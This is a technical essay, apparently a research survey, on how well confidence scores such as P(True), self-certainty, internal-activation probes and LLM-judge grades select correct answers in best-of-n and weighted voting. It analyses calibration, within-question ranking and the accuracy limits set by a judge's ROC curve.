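The signal with the lowest calibration error was the least useful of the four, and the one with the highest error was the second most useful. Ordering the signals by how well they ranked answers to the same question matched their order of usefulness. P(True) ranked answers best, but its score of 62.3 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected by chance. Four signals are a small sample, but *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) also reports that the best-calibrated methods are not always the best at identifying correct answers.

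A real classifier can behave much like the difficulty score. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations just before the model writes an answer. With Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, the probe had an ECE of 0.015 and an overall AUROC of 0.948 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, but an AUROC of only 0.743 among answers to the same question. On NQ-open, a set of real search queries, AUROC was 0.826 overall and 0.587 among answers to the same question. The probe mostly detected which questions the model could answer, and returning the answer with the highest probe score did about as well as majority voting.

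The same probe failed in the opposite way when Xi and colleagues applied it to mathematics problems without retraining. It still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but its ECE was 0.398. The confidence the model stated in words had an ECE of 0.045 but a much worse AUROC, 0.638. Its ECE was low only because the model got 94 percent of these problems right, so even full confidence in every answer would have been only slightly too high.

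### What a correlation of 0.47 was worth

People who use a model as a judge often check it with a single number, the correlation between its grades and some trusted reference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tests how well that correlation predicts the judge's performance at best-of-4, where it picks the best of four answers. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers, three from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one from a 405-billion-parameter version. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 100. The reference scores came with the dataset, and Landesberg acknowledges that they only approximate true quality.

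Across all the answers, the correlation was 0.47. After subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores, which leaves only the differences between answers to the same prompt, it was 0.27. To see what this meant for selection, Landesberg computed how much of the possible gain the judge captured:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{quality of judge's picks}-\text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of best answers}-\text{quality of random picks}}$$

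GPT-5 recovered 21.0 percent of the gap between the average score of random picks and that of the best answers. If random picks average 0.74 and the best answers average 0.90, this recovery means that the judge's picks average 0.774. GPT-5 picked the best answer for 31.6 percent of prompts, compared with about 25 percent by chance.

Each score is the sum of its prompt's average and the answer's deviation from that average. The overall correlation therefore has a part from between prompts and a part from within them. Differences between prompts made up 74 percent of the variance in GPT-5's grades and 81 percent of the variance in the reference scores. With $r_b$ for the correlation between prompt averages and $r_w$ for the correlation within prompts,

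$$r=r_b\sqrt{0.74\times0.81}+r_w\sqrt{0.26\times0.19}\approx0.41+0.06$$

So about seven eighths of the 0.47 came from agreement about which prompts had good answers on the whole. If GPT-5 had given all four answers their prompt's average grade, the overall correlation would have been slightly higher, at about 0.48, and recovery would have been zero.

The results also depend on the mix of candidate answers. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2 percent, although the judge was no better at telling the four similar answers apart. On 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, most of the variance in correctness was between answers to the same problem. The two correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30, and recovery was 30 percent.

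Landesberg repeated the main test with five other judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The within-prompt correlation is lower than the overall correlation in every case, but judges with a higher overall correlation also recovered more. Overall correlation was therefore a fair guide to which judge to use, though it poorly predicted how much that judge's choices would gain. Recalibrating these judges with an increasing function raised their overall correlation by about 23 percent on average and lowered recovery by 0.3 points, much as expected, since an increasing function never reverses the order of two scores.

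### Ties, and what might break them

GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades, and it gave both answers the same grade in about 67 percent of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. The reference scores tied in 16 percent of pairs. When GPT-5's grades differed, they put the two answers in the same order as the reference scores 67.6 percent of the time.

Landesberg then asked GPT-5 to compare two answers directly, on 7,000 pairs. In this best-of-2 test, ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent and recovery rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. Where separate grades had tied and the reference had a preference, direct comparison nearly always produced a winner, and it was right 78.5 percent of the time. GPT-5 could therefore tell many of these answers apart even though its grades didn't show it. (The pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which raises recovery for both methods.)

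The gain did not carry over to best-of-4. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3 percent when it compared every answer with every other, and 26.2 percent when it graded each answer separately. For GPT-5, the figures were 68.6 and 79.8 percent. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, and GPT-5's 79.8 percent is so far from the 21.0 percent in the main test that neither figure deserves much weight.

The judge in the main test wrote its grades as text, and Landesberg did not read the token probabilities behind them, so the study doesn't show that the mean of the judgment distribution would break ties usefully. The nearest evidence is a test on 500 prompts in which Landesberg averaged five sampled grades per answer, which approximates that mean. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99 to 29 percent, but accuracy rose only from 48.4 to 51.4 percent.

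Landesberg did read token probabilities in a smaller calibration test on 490 pairs, and compared them with probabilities the judge wrote down. For the token probabilities, the judge chose A or B and the program read the probabilities of the two labels. For the written ones, the judge stated the probability that A was better. The average gap between probability and outcome was 0.27 for the token probabilities and 0.12 for the written ones. A was better only 61 percent of the time in pairs where its token probability averaged 0.98, and 76 percent of the time in pairs where its written probability averaged 0.88.

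These averages weight all five bins equally, regardless of how many pairs each holds. Most token probabilities fell in the two extreme bins, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37, so their ordinary ECE would probably be even worse. The result covers one kind of judge and one kind of question. Badshah and colleagues found that, for smaller open judges, confidence stated in words separated right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance.

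### Which uses need which property

Choosing among answers to one question needs only within-question ranking. The other uses depend on the size of the scores as well.

Abstaining means withholding an answer whose score is too low. A user who wants at most one answer in ten to be wrong can safely set the threshold at 0.9 if the score is calibrated. With the squeezed score, every answer passes that threshold and half are wrong. The user can choose a better threshold from labelled examples, but only if the score ranks answers well across questions. Those examples should also be answers that the program selected in the same way, because the highest of many scores tends to be an overestimate.

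In weighted voting, each sampled answer counts for as many votes as its score. Suppose one sample gives 12 and scores 0.9, while two give 15 and score 0.5 each. The answer 15 wins by 1.0 to 0.9. If the scores are cubed, 12 wins by 0.73 to 0.25, although the order of the samples hasn't changed. Weighted voting therefore needs scores on a suitable scale, but that scale can be set after the judge has produced the scores. Taubenfeld and colleagues do this by passing the scores through a softmax whose temperature they tune on held-out questions. A very low temperature turns the vote into best-of-n, and a very high one turns it into plain majority voting. For P(True), whose values lie close together, the adjustment raised the saving in samples from 32 to 46 percent.

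The size of the scores also matters when a program divides computation among questions. For example, it can stop sampling once an answer scores above 0.95 and use the computation saved on questions where no answer has. If the scores are overconfident, the program stops too early on questions that need more work. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a verifier that reads all the candidate answers together and used its scores to stop generation in this way. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it matched the best accuracy of verifiers that read one candidate at a time, using less than half the tokens.

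Kim and colleagues also argue that better calibration improves best-of-n itself, which seems to contradict the argument about order. With 64 candidates per problem on AMC12, an American school competition, their verifier's accuracy was 58.7 percent, against 55.2 percent for the best alternative. But better calibration would not have changed any of the verifier's choices if the ranking had stayed the same. Their main evidence of better calibration is a lower Brier score, which also falls when ranking improves, and reading the candidates together gave the verifier information that could improve both.

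In training, the size of the reward determines how strongly each answer is encouraged. Suppose three answers to a question have P(True) values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Group-relative training subtracts the average, 0.5, leaving +0.4, 0 and −0.4. If a distorted judge gives the cubes of these values instead, the average is 0.285 and the differences are +0.44, −0.16 and −0.28. The middle answer, which training should have left alone, now becomes less likely. Calibration isn't enough here either, because the difficulty score is perfectly calibrated but gives every answer to a question the same reward, so the differences are all zero and the policy learns nothing.

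## How well a model's verdicts pick among its own answers

### The first tests, in 2022 and 2023

The earliest large study of P(True), by Kadavath and colleagues, used language models that are now four years old. The models had 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and none had been trained to judge answers. They answered trivia questions, did arithmetic and grade-school mathematics, completed passages from stories and wrote short programs, then judged their own answers.

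Without examples in the prompt, the models judged their own answers poorly. P(True) was close to 50 percent for typical answers and badly calibrated. The models were better at judging answers that people had written. On a mix of right and wrong options from multiple-choice questions, the largest model's probabilities closely matched how often the options were right, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

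Two additions to the prompt helped. Twenty examples of judged answers mainly improved calibration and did less to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Showing the judge five of the model's own samples for comparison helped a lot on short answers but less on programs and worked mathematics solutions, probably because it is easy to see which of five short answers is most common, while five programs seldom match word for word. Using both additions gave the best Brier score in every case.

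With these prompts, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct far more often than answers in general, and the gap grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues take this as a sign that models improve faster at judging answers than at giving them. But the test pools answers to different questions, so even the difficulty score, which can't distinguish between answers to the same question, could select answers that are correct more often than average.

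Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, tested how well a model chooses among its own answers. They sampled four answers to each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and compared three methods. In the first, the prompt lists all the answers with letters, and the program picks the answer whose letter has the highest probability, averaged over shuffled orders. In the second, the model judges each answer alone, and the program picks the one with the highest probability of "Yes". The third is a hybrid that picks an answer from the list, then uses that answer's "Yes" probability to decide whether to show it to the user.

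Accuracy in this table is the percentage of chosen answers that a GPT-3 model fine-tuned to imitate human raters classified as truthful. AUROC measures how well the score separates good choices from bad ones across questions.

| Method | PaLM-2 Large, accuracy | PaLM-2 Large, AUROC | GPT-3, accuracy | GPT-3, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability per token | 52.8 | 0.50 | 67.2 | 0.42 |
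| Choosing from a list | 58.3 | 0.53 | 72.2 | 0.48 |
| Judging each answer alone | 59.1 | 0.74 | 67.8 | 0.48 |
| Hybrid | 58.3 | 0.74 | 72.2 | 0.52 |

PaLM-2 was about equally accurate whether it chose from a list of its answers or judged each one separately. GPT-3 was over 4 points more accurate when it chose from a list, and judging each answer separately was barely more accurate than picking the answer whose wording it found most probable.

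The list gives a poor confidence score because the answers share the total probability. If two of the four are correct, each may get about half, and the model looks less sure than if only one were correct. Ren and colleagues added "None of the above" to the list and treated a low probability for it as confidence in the chosen answer. This raised PaLM-2's AUROC from 0.53 to 0.73. Kadavath and colleagues had found that their models tended not to choose "none of the above", and that offering it made accuracy and calibration worse. Both results can hold because the option's probability can be informative even if the model rarely picks it.

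However, the comparison omits majority voting and a random choice among the four answers. Its baseline is the probability of an answer's wording, which did no better than chance at separating good choices from bad ones, so beating it proves little. Rewriting the answers helped at least as much as scoring them differently. When PaLM-2 first criticized and revised each answer, accuracy with separate judging rose from 59.1 to 66.3 percent.

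### Verdicts against majority voting

Later studies include majority voting, but the best evidence for P(True) comes from using it to weight the votes. Taubenfeld and colleagues did this for models with 2 to 123 billion parameters. Compared with plain voting on the same number of samples, weighting raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 percent with five samples per question and 1.1 percent with ten. These are relative gains, so a model that gets 70 percent right by plain voting would get 71.1 percent with five samples or 70.8 percent with ten.

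These gains and the 46 percent saving in samples from the same experiment are two measures of the same improvement. The saving looks much larger because plain voting gains so little from each extra sample that it needed about 19 to match ten weighted ones. The verdicts also take little compute. The model has already processed its own answer, so the program only adds a prompt of about 20 tokens and reads one more token, whereas another sample takes hundreds.

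Weighting a vote is easier than picking a single winner, because the other votes can outweigh a bad verdict. The next table shows how much this matters for self-certainty by comparing three ways to choose from the same samples. The first answer that a program can extract serves as a random choice, since the order of the samples is arbitrary. Kang and colleagues ran the first five comparisons. The last comes from *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and is an average over five newer models, including Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, on competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

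| Model and task | n | First answer | Highest self-certainty | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 64 | 82.1 | 88.9 | 91.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, competition mathematics (MATH) | 64 | 49.1 | 56.7 | 63.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LiveBench-Math | 32 | 17.7 | 22.0 | 26.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, predicting a program's output | 64 | 42.9 | 45.8 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH level 3 | 64 | 81.4 | 84.1 | 87.6 |
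| Five models of 2025 and 2026, AIME and GPQA-Diamond | 256 | – | 73.9 | 78.7 |

In every test Kang and colleagues ran, self-certainty beat random choice, but its gain was only two fifths to three quarters as large as voting's. Asking the model to name the response most consistent with the others also did worse than voting. With eight samples from Llama-3.1-8B, that method scored 54.7 percent on MATH, about the same as self-certainty, while voting scored 58.6 percent.

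Combining the two signals does slightly better than voting alone. Kang and colleagues rank the $n$ responses by self-certainty and give the response at rank $r$ a number of votes equal to

$$v(r)=(n-r+1)^p$$

When $p=0$, every response gets one vote, and when $p$ is very large, only the top-ranked response counts. On MATH with 64 samples, voting with $p=1.2$ scored 64.1 percent, compared with 63.4 percent for plain voting. In the test on newer models, voting weighted by rank scored 79.6 percent, compared with 78.7 percent for plain voting.

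Small gains in a weighted vote are weak evidence about how good the ranking is. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five responses, where four share a wrong answer and score 1 each, while the only correct one scores 2. The ranking is perfect and best-of-n would return the correct answer, but the wrong answer wins the weighted vote by 4 to 2. They therefore measured ranking directly. On average, a correct response had higher self-certainty than a wrong response to the same question 61.5 percent of the time, with a range from 67.2 percent for Qwen3-8B to 52.9 percent for GPT-OSS-20B, which is close to guessing. The average is close to the 62.3 percent that Taubenfeld and colleagues measured for P(True), on older models and different questions. So there is no strong reason to expect P(True) alone to beat a vote where the answers can be counted.

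Self-certainty was better at comparing questions. When a model answered one question correctly more often than another, its average self-certainty was higher on the first question 73.3 percent of the time.

The usefulness of a certainty measure also depends on which part of the response it covers. Zhou and colleagues measured the gap between the logits of the most likely and the twentieth most likely token. Over the first 1,000 tokens, this gap did not help identify which response to a question was correct (AUROC 0.500), but it did help indicate how hard the question was. Over the last 1,000 tokens, AUROC rose to 0.626. They used the early gap to decide how many responses to sample and the late gap to weight the votes. This method scored 79.5 percent, against 78.7 for a plain vote over 256 responses, and generated 82 percent fewer tokens. Most of the benefit was the reduction in tokens, which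 came from recognizing easy questions.

### Best-of-three with vision-language models

The clearest recent test of P(True) as the only selector uses models that accept images as well as text. In *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) compared 34 confidence scores on 20 datasets. They left out majority voting because many of the questions are open-ended.

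In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B answered each question three times in its thinking mode, where it reasons before answering. The model judged each answer without seeing the other two, and the program returned the answer with the highest score. The average of the three runs shows what a random choice would achieve.

| Test | Average of three runs | P(True) Search | P(True) Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
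| MMMU (questions from many college subjects) | 67.8 | 70.0 | 68.1 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 81.4 | 84.1 | 81.5 |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | 87.8 | 89.4 | 87.8 |
| WildVision (open-ended requests) | 54.6 | 57.7 | 53.9 |
| MMSafetyBench (resisting harmful requests) | 67.5 | 68.5 | 67.8 |

P(True) Search looks through the judge's reply for the word "True" or "False" and uses the probability at that point. It beat a random choice by 1 to 3 points on all five tests. The other variant, P(True) Confidence, isn't designed for models that reason before answering, and overall it did no better than a random choice. Whether the verdicts were useful therefore depended on how the program read the reply. The gain on WildVision is uncertain because results there varied by more than 2 points between repetitions. P(True) Search was also among the best of 34 scores, and the best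 of many scores tend to look better than they are.

Best-of-three with a single model avoids the problem of comparing scores from different models. When the answers come from different models, each model judges its own answer, and the program compares the scores as if they were on the same scale. Smith and Ferrie paired GLM-4.6V-Flash with Qwen3.5-9B, both without thinking. Alone, the two models score 62.5 and 72.3 percent on MMMU. P(True) Search scored 66.7 percent on the pair, slightly below the 67.4 percent expected from choosing between their answers at random.

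P(True) Confidence scored a high 72.5 on the same pair, but the figures show that it almost always chose Qwen. On OCRBench, where GLM is the better of the two, it scored 84.0, exactly what Qwen scores alone. When Smith and Ferrie paired GLM with Qwen in thinking mode, it almost always chose GLM, which lowered its MMMU score to 62.4 percent, compared with 67.7 for Qwen alone. In both cases its choice depended on which model gives higher confidence scores, and hardly on which answer was right.

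In two mixtures of mostly older models, P(True) Search fell more than 30 percent below the best member on OCRVQA, a set of questions about text in images. Some mixtures beat their best member, but Smith and Ferrie recommend starting with several answers from one strong model, because even the worst result is then that of a good model.

### What length and format can do alone

A selector may beat random choice without evaluating the content of the answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) shows this with a probe of a model's internal activations rather than with P(True), but the problem applies to both.

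Kirin sampled four answers to each of a set of logic questions from Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters. Of the questions held out for testing, 39 had both correct and incorrect answers among the four. The probe picked a correct answer on 34 of them, compared with 23 expected from random choice. A second selector picked a correct answer on 35, using only the answer's length, whether it had a line marked as the final answer, and whether it had hit the token limit. This second result weakens the probe's score as evidence that the activations reveal which answer is right.

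The explanation is that the program couldn't parse at least one of the four answers on 34 of the 39 questions, usually because the model had run out of tokens. On 26 questions, avoiding those answers was enough to guarantee a correct pick.

Kirin then resampled until every question had four answers that the program could parse. After this, 32 questions had both correct and incorrect answers. The probe picked a correct answer on 27 of them, and a simple selector based on length and format did so on 24. Random choice would average 20.7. The probe may be better than the simple selector, but with 32 questions the difference could easily be due to chance.

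Kang and colleagues' tests partly control for this, because their baseline also skips responses without an extractable answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 77.5 percent on MATH level 3 when it always wrote the most likely next token, 81.4 percent when the first extractable answer was taken from its samples, and 84.1 percent when the most self-certain response was chosen. More than half of the apparent 6.6-point gain therefore required no confidence score. P(True)'s gains in the best-of-three test need the same check, because a model that reasons at length sometimes never reaches an answer, and rejecting those attempts could by itself raise accuracy by a point or two.

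A selector can pick up cues other than length and format. In another of Kirin's tests, the probe read only the first 48 tokens of each answer, before the model had stated a conclusion. It scored the correct answer above the wrong one in 76 percent of pairs where the wrong answer went on to reach its conclusion first, but in only 52 percent of the others. The probe may therefore have been detecting signs that an answer was rushing to its conclusion.

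### Why a model's own answers are hard to judge

A model's wrong answers are mostly ones it finds plausible, so sampling leaves out many that would be easy to reject. A model that thinks James Monroe and Thomas Jefferson are about equally likely to have been the third president will write both names, then have trouble saying which is right because it judges them with the same partial knowledge. It could easily reject "Taylor Swift", but it wouldn't write that answer. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's samples may lie close to its own boundary between true and false, and that this may be why P(True) was so often near 50 percent. They also note that the model may be overconfident about what it wrote.

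Another piece of evidence is that answers from smaller models were easier for judges of every size to classify. This fits the idea of a boundary, but it could also be simply because weaker models make cruder mistakes. Small judges had more trouble with the large model's answers than with their own, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the main problem were that the same model wrote and judged the answers. However, all four models had similar training and so probably shared many gaps in knowledge, which means the comparison can't show how much an unrelated judge would help.

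Using the same model to write and judge answers also limits what P(True) can add to voting. If P(True) for each answer is exactly the probability that the model would write that answer, the answer with the highest P(True) is the one that would win a vote over a very large number of samples. Choosing by P(True) can then still beat a small vote, where a less probable answer sometimes wins by chance, but the advantage disappears as the number of samples grows. Taubenfeld and colleagues' gains were in fact larger with five samples than with ten. To beat a large vote, P(True) has to reflect information that doesn't affect what the model writes.

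Choosing among a model's sampled answers can't correct an error that the model makes every time. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 trivia questions right. On 20 of the other 30, it has learned a false fact and always gives the same wrong answer, and on the remaining ten it is guessing. Choosing among samples can help only with those ten. On the 20, the false fact leads the model both to give the wrong answer and to assign it a high P(True). A judge trained on different data might recognize the error, but it could only withhold the answer, since none of the samples is correct.

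Such errors aren't rare. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined cases in which at least 80 percent of a model's samples gave the same answer. For GPT-4.1, that answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. The correlation between agreement and correctness was at most 0.6 for every combination of model and test. Zhou and colleagues found both correct and wrong responses in only 865 of their 1,290 combinations of model and question. In the remaining third, the responses were either all correct or all wrong, so no selector could have made a difference.

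### When checking is easier than solving

Self-judgment is more promising when an answer can be checked without solving the problem again. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a lot of trial division, but checking the answer "89 × 97" takes one multiplication. Similarly, a proposed solution to an equation can be substituted back in, and a program can be run on examples. A model that can't reliably find these answers may still recognize a correct one. The name of the third president can't be checked this way. Someone who doesn't know it can compare it with related facts, such as the dates of each presidency, but has no procedure for confirming it.

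Kadavath and colleagues see the growing gap between accuracy on all answers and accuracy on answers with a P(True) above 0.5 as consistent with the intuition that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Their results don't establish that this explains the gap, since it also grew on tasks such as trivia, where checking has no obvious advantage. Showing the model comparison samples helped least on mathematics and programming, where checking should help most.

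Part of the problem may be that the program usually reads P(True) right after the prompt, which leaves the judge no room to write out the multiplication or trace the program line by line. Letting the judge reason first gives it that room but uses many more tokens per candidate. The best-of-three gains with Qwen3.5-9B came from running the model in thinking mode. The gains on mathematics with images were among the largest, but those on WildVision's open-ended requests, which usually need no calculation, were just as large.

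## What happens as more candidates are compared

A judge that picks well among four answers may pick badly among 64. Best-of-*n* selects the answer the judge scores highest, whether or not it is correct. Because the judge doesn't improve as *n* grows, a larger *n* gives more chances for a wrong answer to score highly.

### The ceiling for a yes/no verdict

Suppose that 30 percent of a model's answers to a question are correct, and that the judge accepts 80 percent of the correct answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones. Accepted correct answers then make up 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of all answers, and accepted wrong ones make up 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. When *n* is large, the judge almost certainly accepts several candidates. The program has to choose among these at random, because they all have the same verdict. The answer it returns is correct with probability

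$$\frac{0.24}{0.24+0.14}\approx0.63$$

Extra candidates don't change this, since they only add accepted answers in the same proportions. With few candidates, the judge sometimes rejects them all. The program then returns a rejected answer, which is correct only about 10 percent of the time.

| n | At least one candidate is correct | Best-of-n returns a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
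| 2 | 51.0% | 42.6% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 55.3% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 62.0% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 63.1% |
| Limit | 100% | 63.2% |

With 16 candidates, at least one is almost always correct, but the program still returns a wrong answer more than a third of the time. Going from 8 candidates to 16 doubles the computation and raises accuracy by about one percentage point.

The ceiling depends on how often the model is right and on how much more often the judge accepts a correct answer than a wrong one. Here the odds of a correct answer start at 3 to 7, and the judge multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which gives 12 to 7, or about 63 percent. If only 5 percent of the answers were correct, accuracy with the same judge would level off at 17 percent. Raising the ceiling to 90 percent on the original question would require a multiplier of 21, so a judge that still accepted 80 percent of correct answers would have to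 accept fewer than 4 percent of wrong ones.

### Only the top of the scale matters in the end

A graded score such as P(True) can have a higher ceiling, because the program can apply a stricter standard than acceptance. How much higher depends on the judge's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers that pass, $T(F)$, against the share of wrong answers that pass, $F$, for every possible pass mark. The area under this curve is AUROC. The curve starts where the pass mark is so high that no wrong answer passes. Its slope there is the rate at which correct answers get the very highest scores divided by the rate at which wrong answers do.

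Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that this slope, $T'(0)$, sets the limit. If a share $a$ of the model's answers is correct, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches

$$\frac{a\,T'(0)}{a\,T'(0)+(1-a)}$$

For the yes/no judge the slope is 4, and the formula gives 63 percent again. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong answer, the curve starts above zero and the limit is 100 percent.

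They also derived the accuracy for any *n* of at least 2:

$$1-(1-a)\,n\int_0^1\big[(1-a)(1-F)+a\,(1-T(F))\big]^{\,n-1}\,dF$$

The part after the first minus sign is the probability that a wrong answer wins. Any of the *n* candidates could be that winner, and each is wrong with probability $1-a$. If a share $F$ of wrong answers scores higher than a wrong candidate, the bracket is the probability that a particular rival scores lower than that candidate. The candidate wins only if all $n-1$ rivals score lower.

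When *n* is 2, the gain over a single answer is $a(1-a)(2\,\text{AUROC}-1)$, so AUROC is the only property of the judge that matters. As *n* grows without bound, the result depends only on the slope at the start of the ROC curve. Two judges can therefore give the same gain with two candidates but very different gains with many. The judges below all have an AUROC of 0.80 on a question with 30 percent correct answers. One is the yes/no judge. Another gives its top score to 60 percent of the correct answers and to no wrong ones. The last gives its bottom score to 60 percent of the wrong answers and to no correct ones. Neither of these two separates correct from wrong among the remaining answers.

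| Judge | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises some correct answers | 42.6% | 61.4% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Yes/no verdict | 42.6% | 55.3% | 63.1% | 63.2% |
| Recognises some wrong answers | 42.6% | 50.1% | 51.7% | 51.7% |

A developer who tries best-of-2 and best-of-4 can't safely extrapolate to best-of-64. Dorner and colleagues proved more generally that almost any results with few candidates are compatible with very different limits as the number of candidates grows.

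They tested the theory on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and MATH500, a harder set. For a few GSM8K questions they sampled 1,000 responses each. Qwen and Llama judges reasoned about each response and graded it from 0 to 10, usually five times, and the average was the score. The predicted accuracies closely matched the measured ones, but this mostly confirms the algebra, because the same responses supplied both the ROC curves and the measurements. The result over the whole of GSM8K is more informative. Judges with 4 and 32 billion parameters did equally well with few candidates, but a noticeable gap opened with more.

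### When accuracy peaks and then falls

Accuracy never falls as *n* grows if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. The curve is concave when answers with higher scores are always at least as likely to be correct as answers with lower scores. Accuracy can fall only if some higher-scoring answers are less likely to be correct than lower-scoring ones, and these may be a very small share of all answers.

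If the yes/no judge scored 2 percent of the wrong answers above every other answer, perhaps because they imitate the layout of a textbook solution, its AUROC would fall only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.79. These wrong answers would make up only 1.4 percent of all answers.

| n | 1 | 4 | 7 | 16 | 64 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30.0% | 53.7% | 57.4% | 52.3% | 26.6% | 0% |

A small search rarely finds one of the deceptive answers, but a large search nearly always does. With 64 candidates, the program does worse than it would by returning the first answer it sampled.

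Researchers call this overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using reward models, which learn to score answers as human raters would. They used a large reward model in place of the humans and trained smaller ones on its judgments. As they searched harder for answers that a small model scored highly, the large model's scores for those answers could first rise and then fall. The result about concave curves assumes that answers are simply right or wrong, so it doesn't apply directly to this study, where quality was a matter of degree.

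### A judge with the wrong target

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses graded quality in a setting simple enough to describe with formulas. Each answer is a number, and its error is its squared distance from the truth. The judge prefers answers close to its own target, which may differ from the truth.

In one such example, the true answer is 1, and the model's guesses follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's target is 3, so it correctly favors higher guesses but overshoots the true answer.

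| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 4.00 |

Suppose the judge picks the guess closest to its target, 3. With four guesses, its pick is usually near 1, which happens to be the truth. With a million, its pick is almost exactly 3. If the judge's target were the truth, the error would keep falling as the number of guesses, *n*, increased, roughly in proportion to $1/n^2$ when *n* is large.

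The program can also draw an answer at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/T}$, instead of always returning the top one. Here $T$ is the selection temperature, which is separate from the temperature at which the model samples its answers. When $T$ is near zero, this is best-of-n, and when $T$ is very high, all candidates are about equally likely to be chosen. In the example with unlimited candidates, the error is 4.00 for best-of-n and 2.00 for an equal-probability random choice, but 0.64 at $T=3$. The softer selection moves the answers only part of the way towards 3, so they end up near 1.

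When selection is soft, the best judge therefore has a target beyond the correct value, as Halder and Pehlevan also derive. At $T=3$, a judge whose target was exactly 1 would leave an error of 0.96, because it would move the answers only part of the way from 0 to 1.

The paper reports a test for the same patterns in language models. Llama-3-8B answered GSM8K questions, and Mistral-7B judged the answers using a deliberately simple prompt. There was a best number of candidates at a fixed selection temperature, and a best temperature at a fixed number of candidates. A more detailed prompt made the judge stronger and lowered the best temperature, as the theory predicts. The paper describes these results as qualitative support, which seems right for a test with small, older models on one set of problems.

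With a much better judge, a 7-billion-parameter model that checks each step of a solution, the error of best-of-n fell almost steadily but slowly as candidates were added. The exponents that Halder and Pehlevan report imply that doubling the number of candidates cuts the error by about 12 percent for Llama-3-8B and 4 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. According to their derivation, strict selection may be risky when bad answers tend to get extreme scores, whether high or low.

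### How selection breaks calibration

A score can be perfectly calibrated on single answers and overconfident on the answers that best-of-n returns. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard. On easy questions, 90 percent of answers score 0.8, and 85 percent of those are correct. On hard questions, only 10 percent of answers score 0.8, and 35 percent of those are correct. All other answers score lower. For a single answer that scores 0.8, the probability of being correct is

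$$\frac{0.90\times0.85+0.10\times0.35}{0.90+0.10}=0.80$$

The score of 0.8 is therefore calibrated. Now the program samples 16 answers to each question and returns the one with the highest score. On an easy question, at least one answer is practically certain to score 0.8. On a hard question, the probability is $1-0.9^{16}\approx0.81$. A winner that scores 0.8 is then correct with probability

$$\frac{1\times0.85+0.81\times0.35}{1+0.81}\approx0.63$$

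| n | Share of 0.8-scoring winners from hard questions | Share of 0.8-scoring winners that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% |
| 4 | 26% | 72% |
| 16 | 45% | 63% |
| Limit | 50% | 60% |

The judge scores each answer as before. But a hard question now has 16 chances to produce a high-scoring answer, so hard questions account for many more of the winning answers that score 0.8. A user who trusts that score will expect one in five of these answers to be wrong, when almost two in five are.

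This can't happen with a score that is calibrated within every question. Such a score would be 0.85 for the high-scoring answers to easy questions and 0.35 for those to hard ones. The candidates are independent samples, so given the question $x$ and an answer's own score, the scores of its rivals carry no further information about whether it is correct. If $i^*$ is the candidate with the highest score,

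$$P(y_{i^*}\text{ correct}\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_n)=P(y_{i^*}\text{ correct}\mid x,s_{i^*})=s_{i^*}$$

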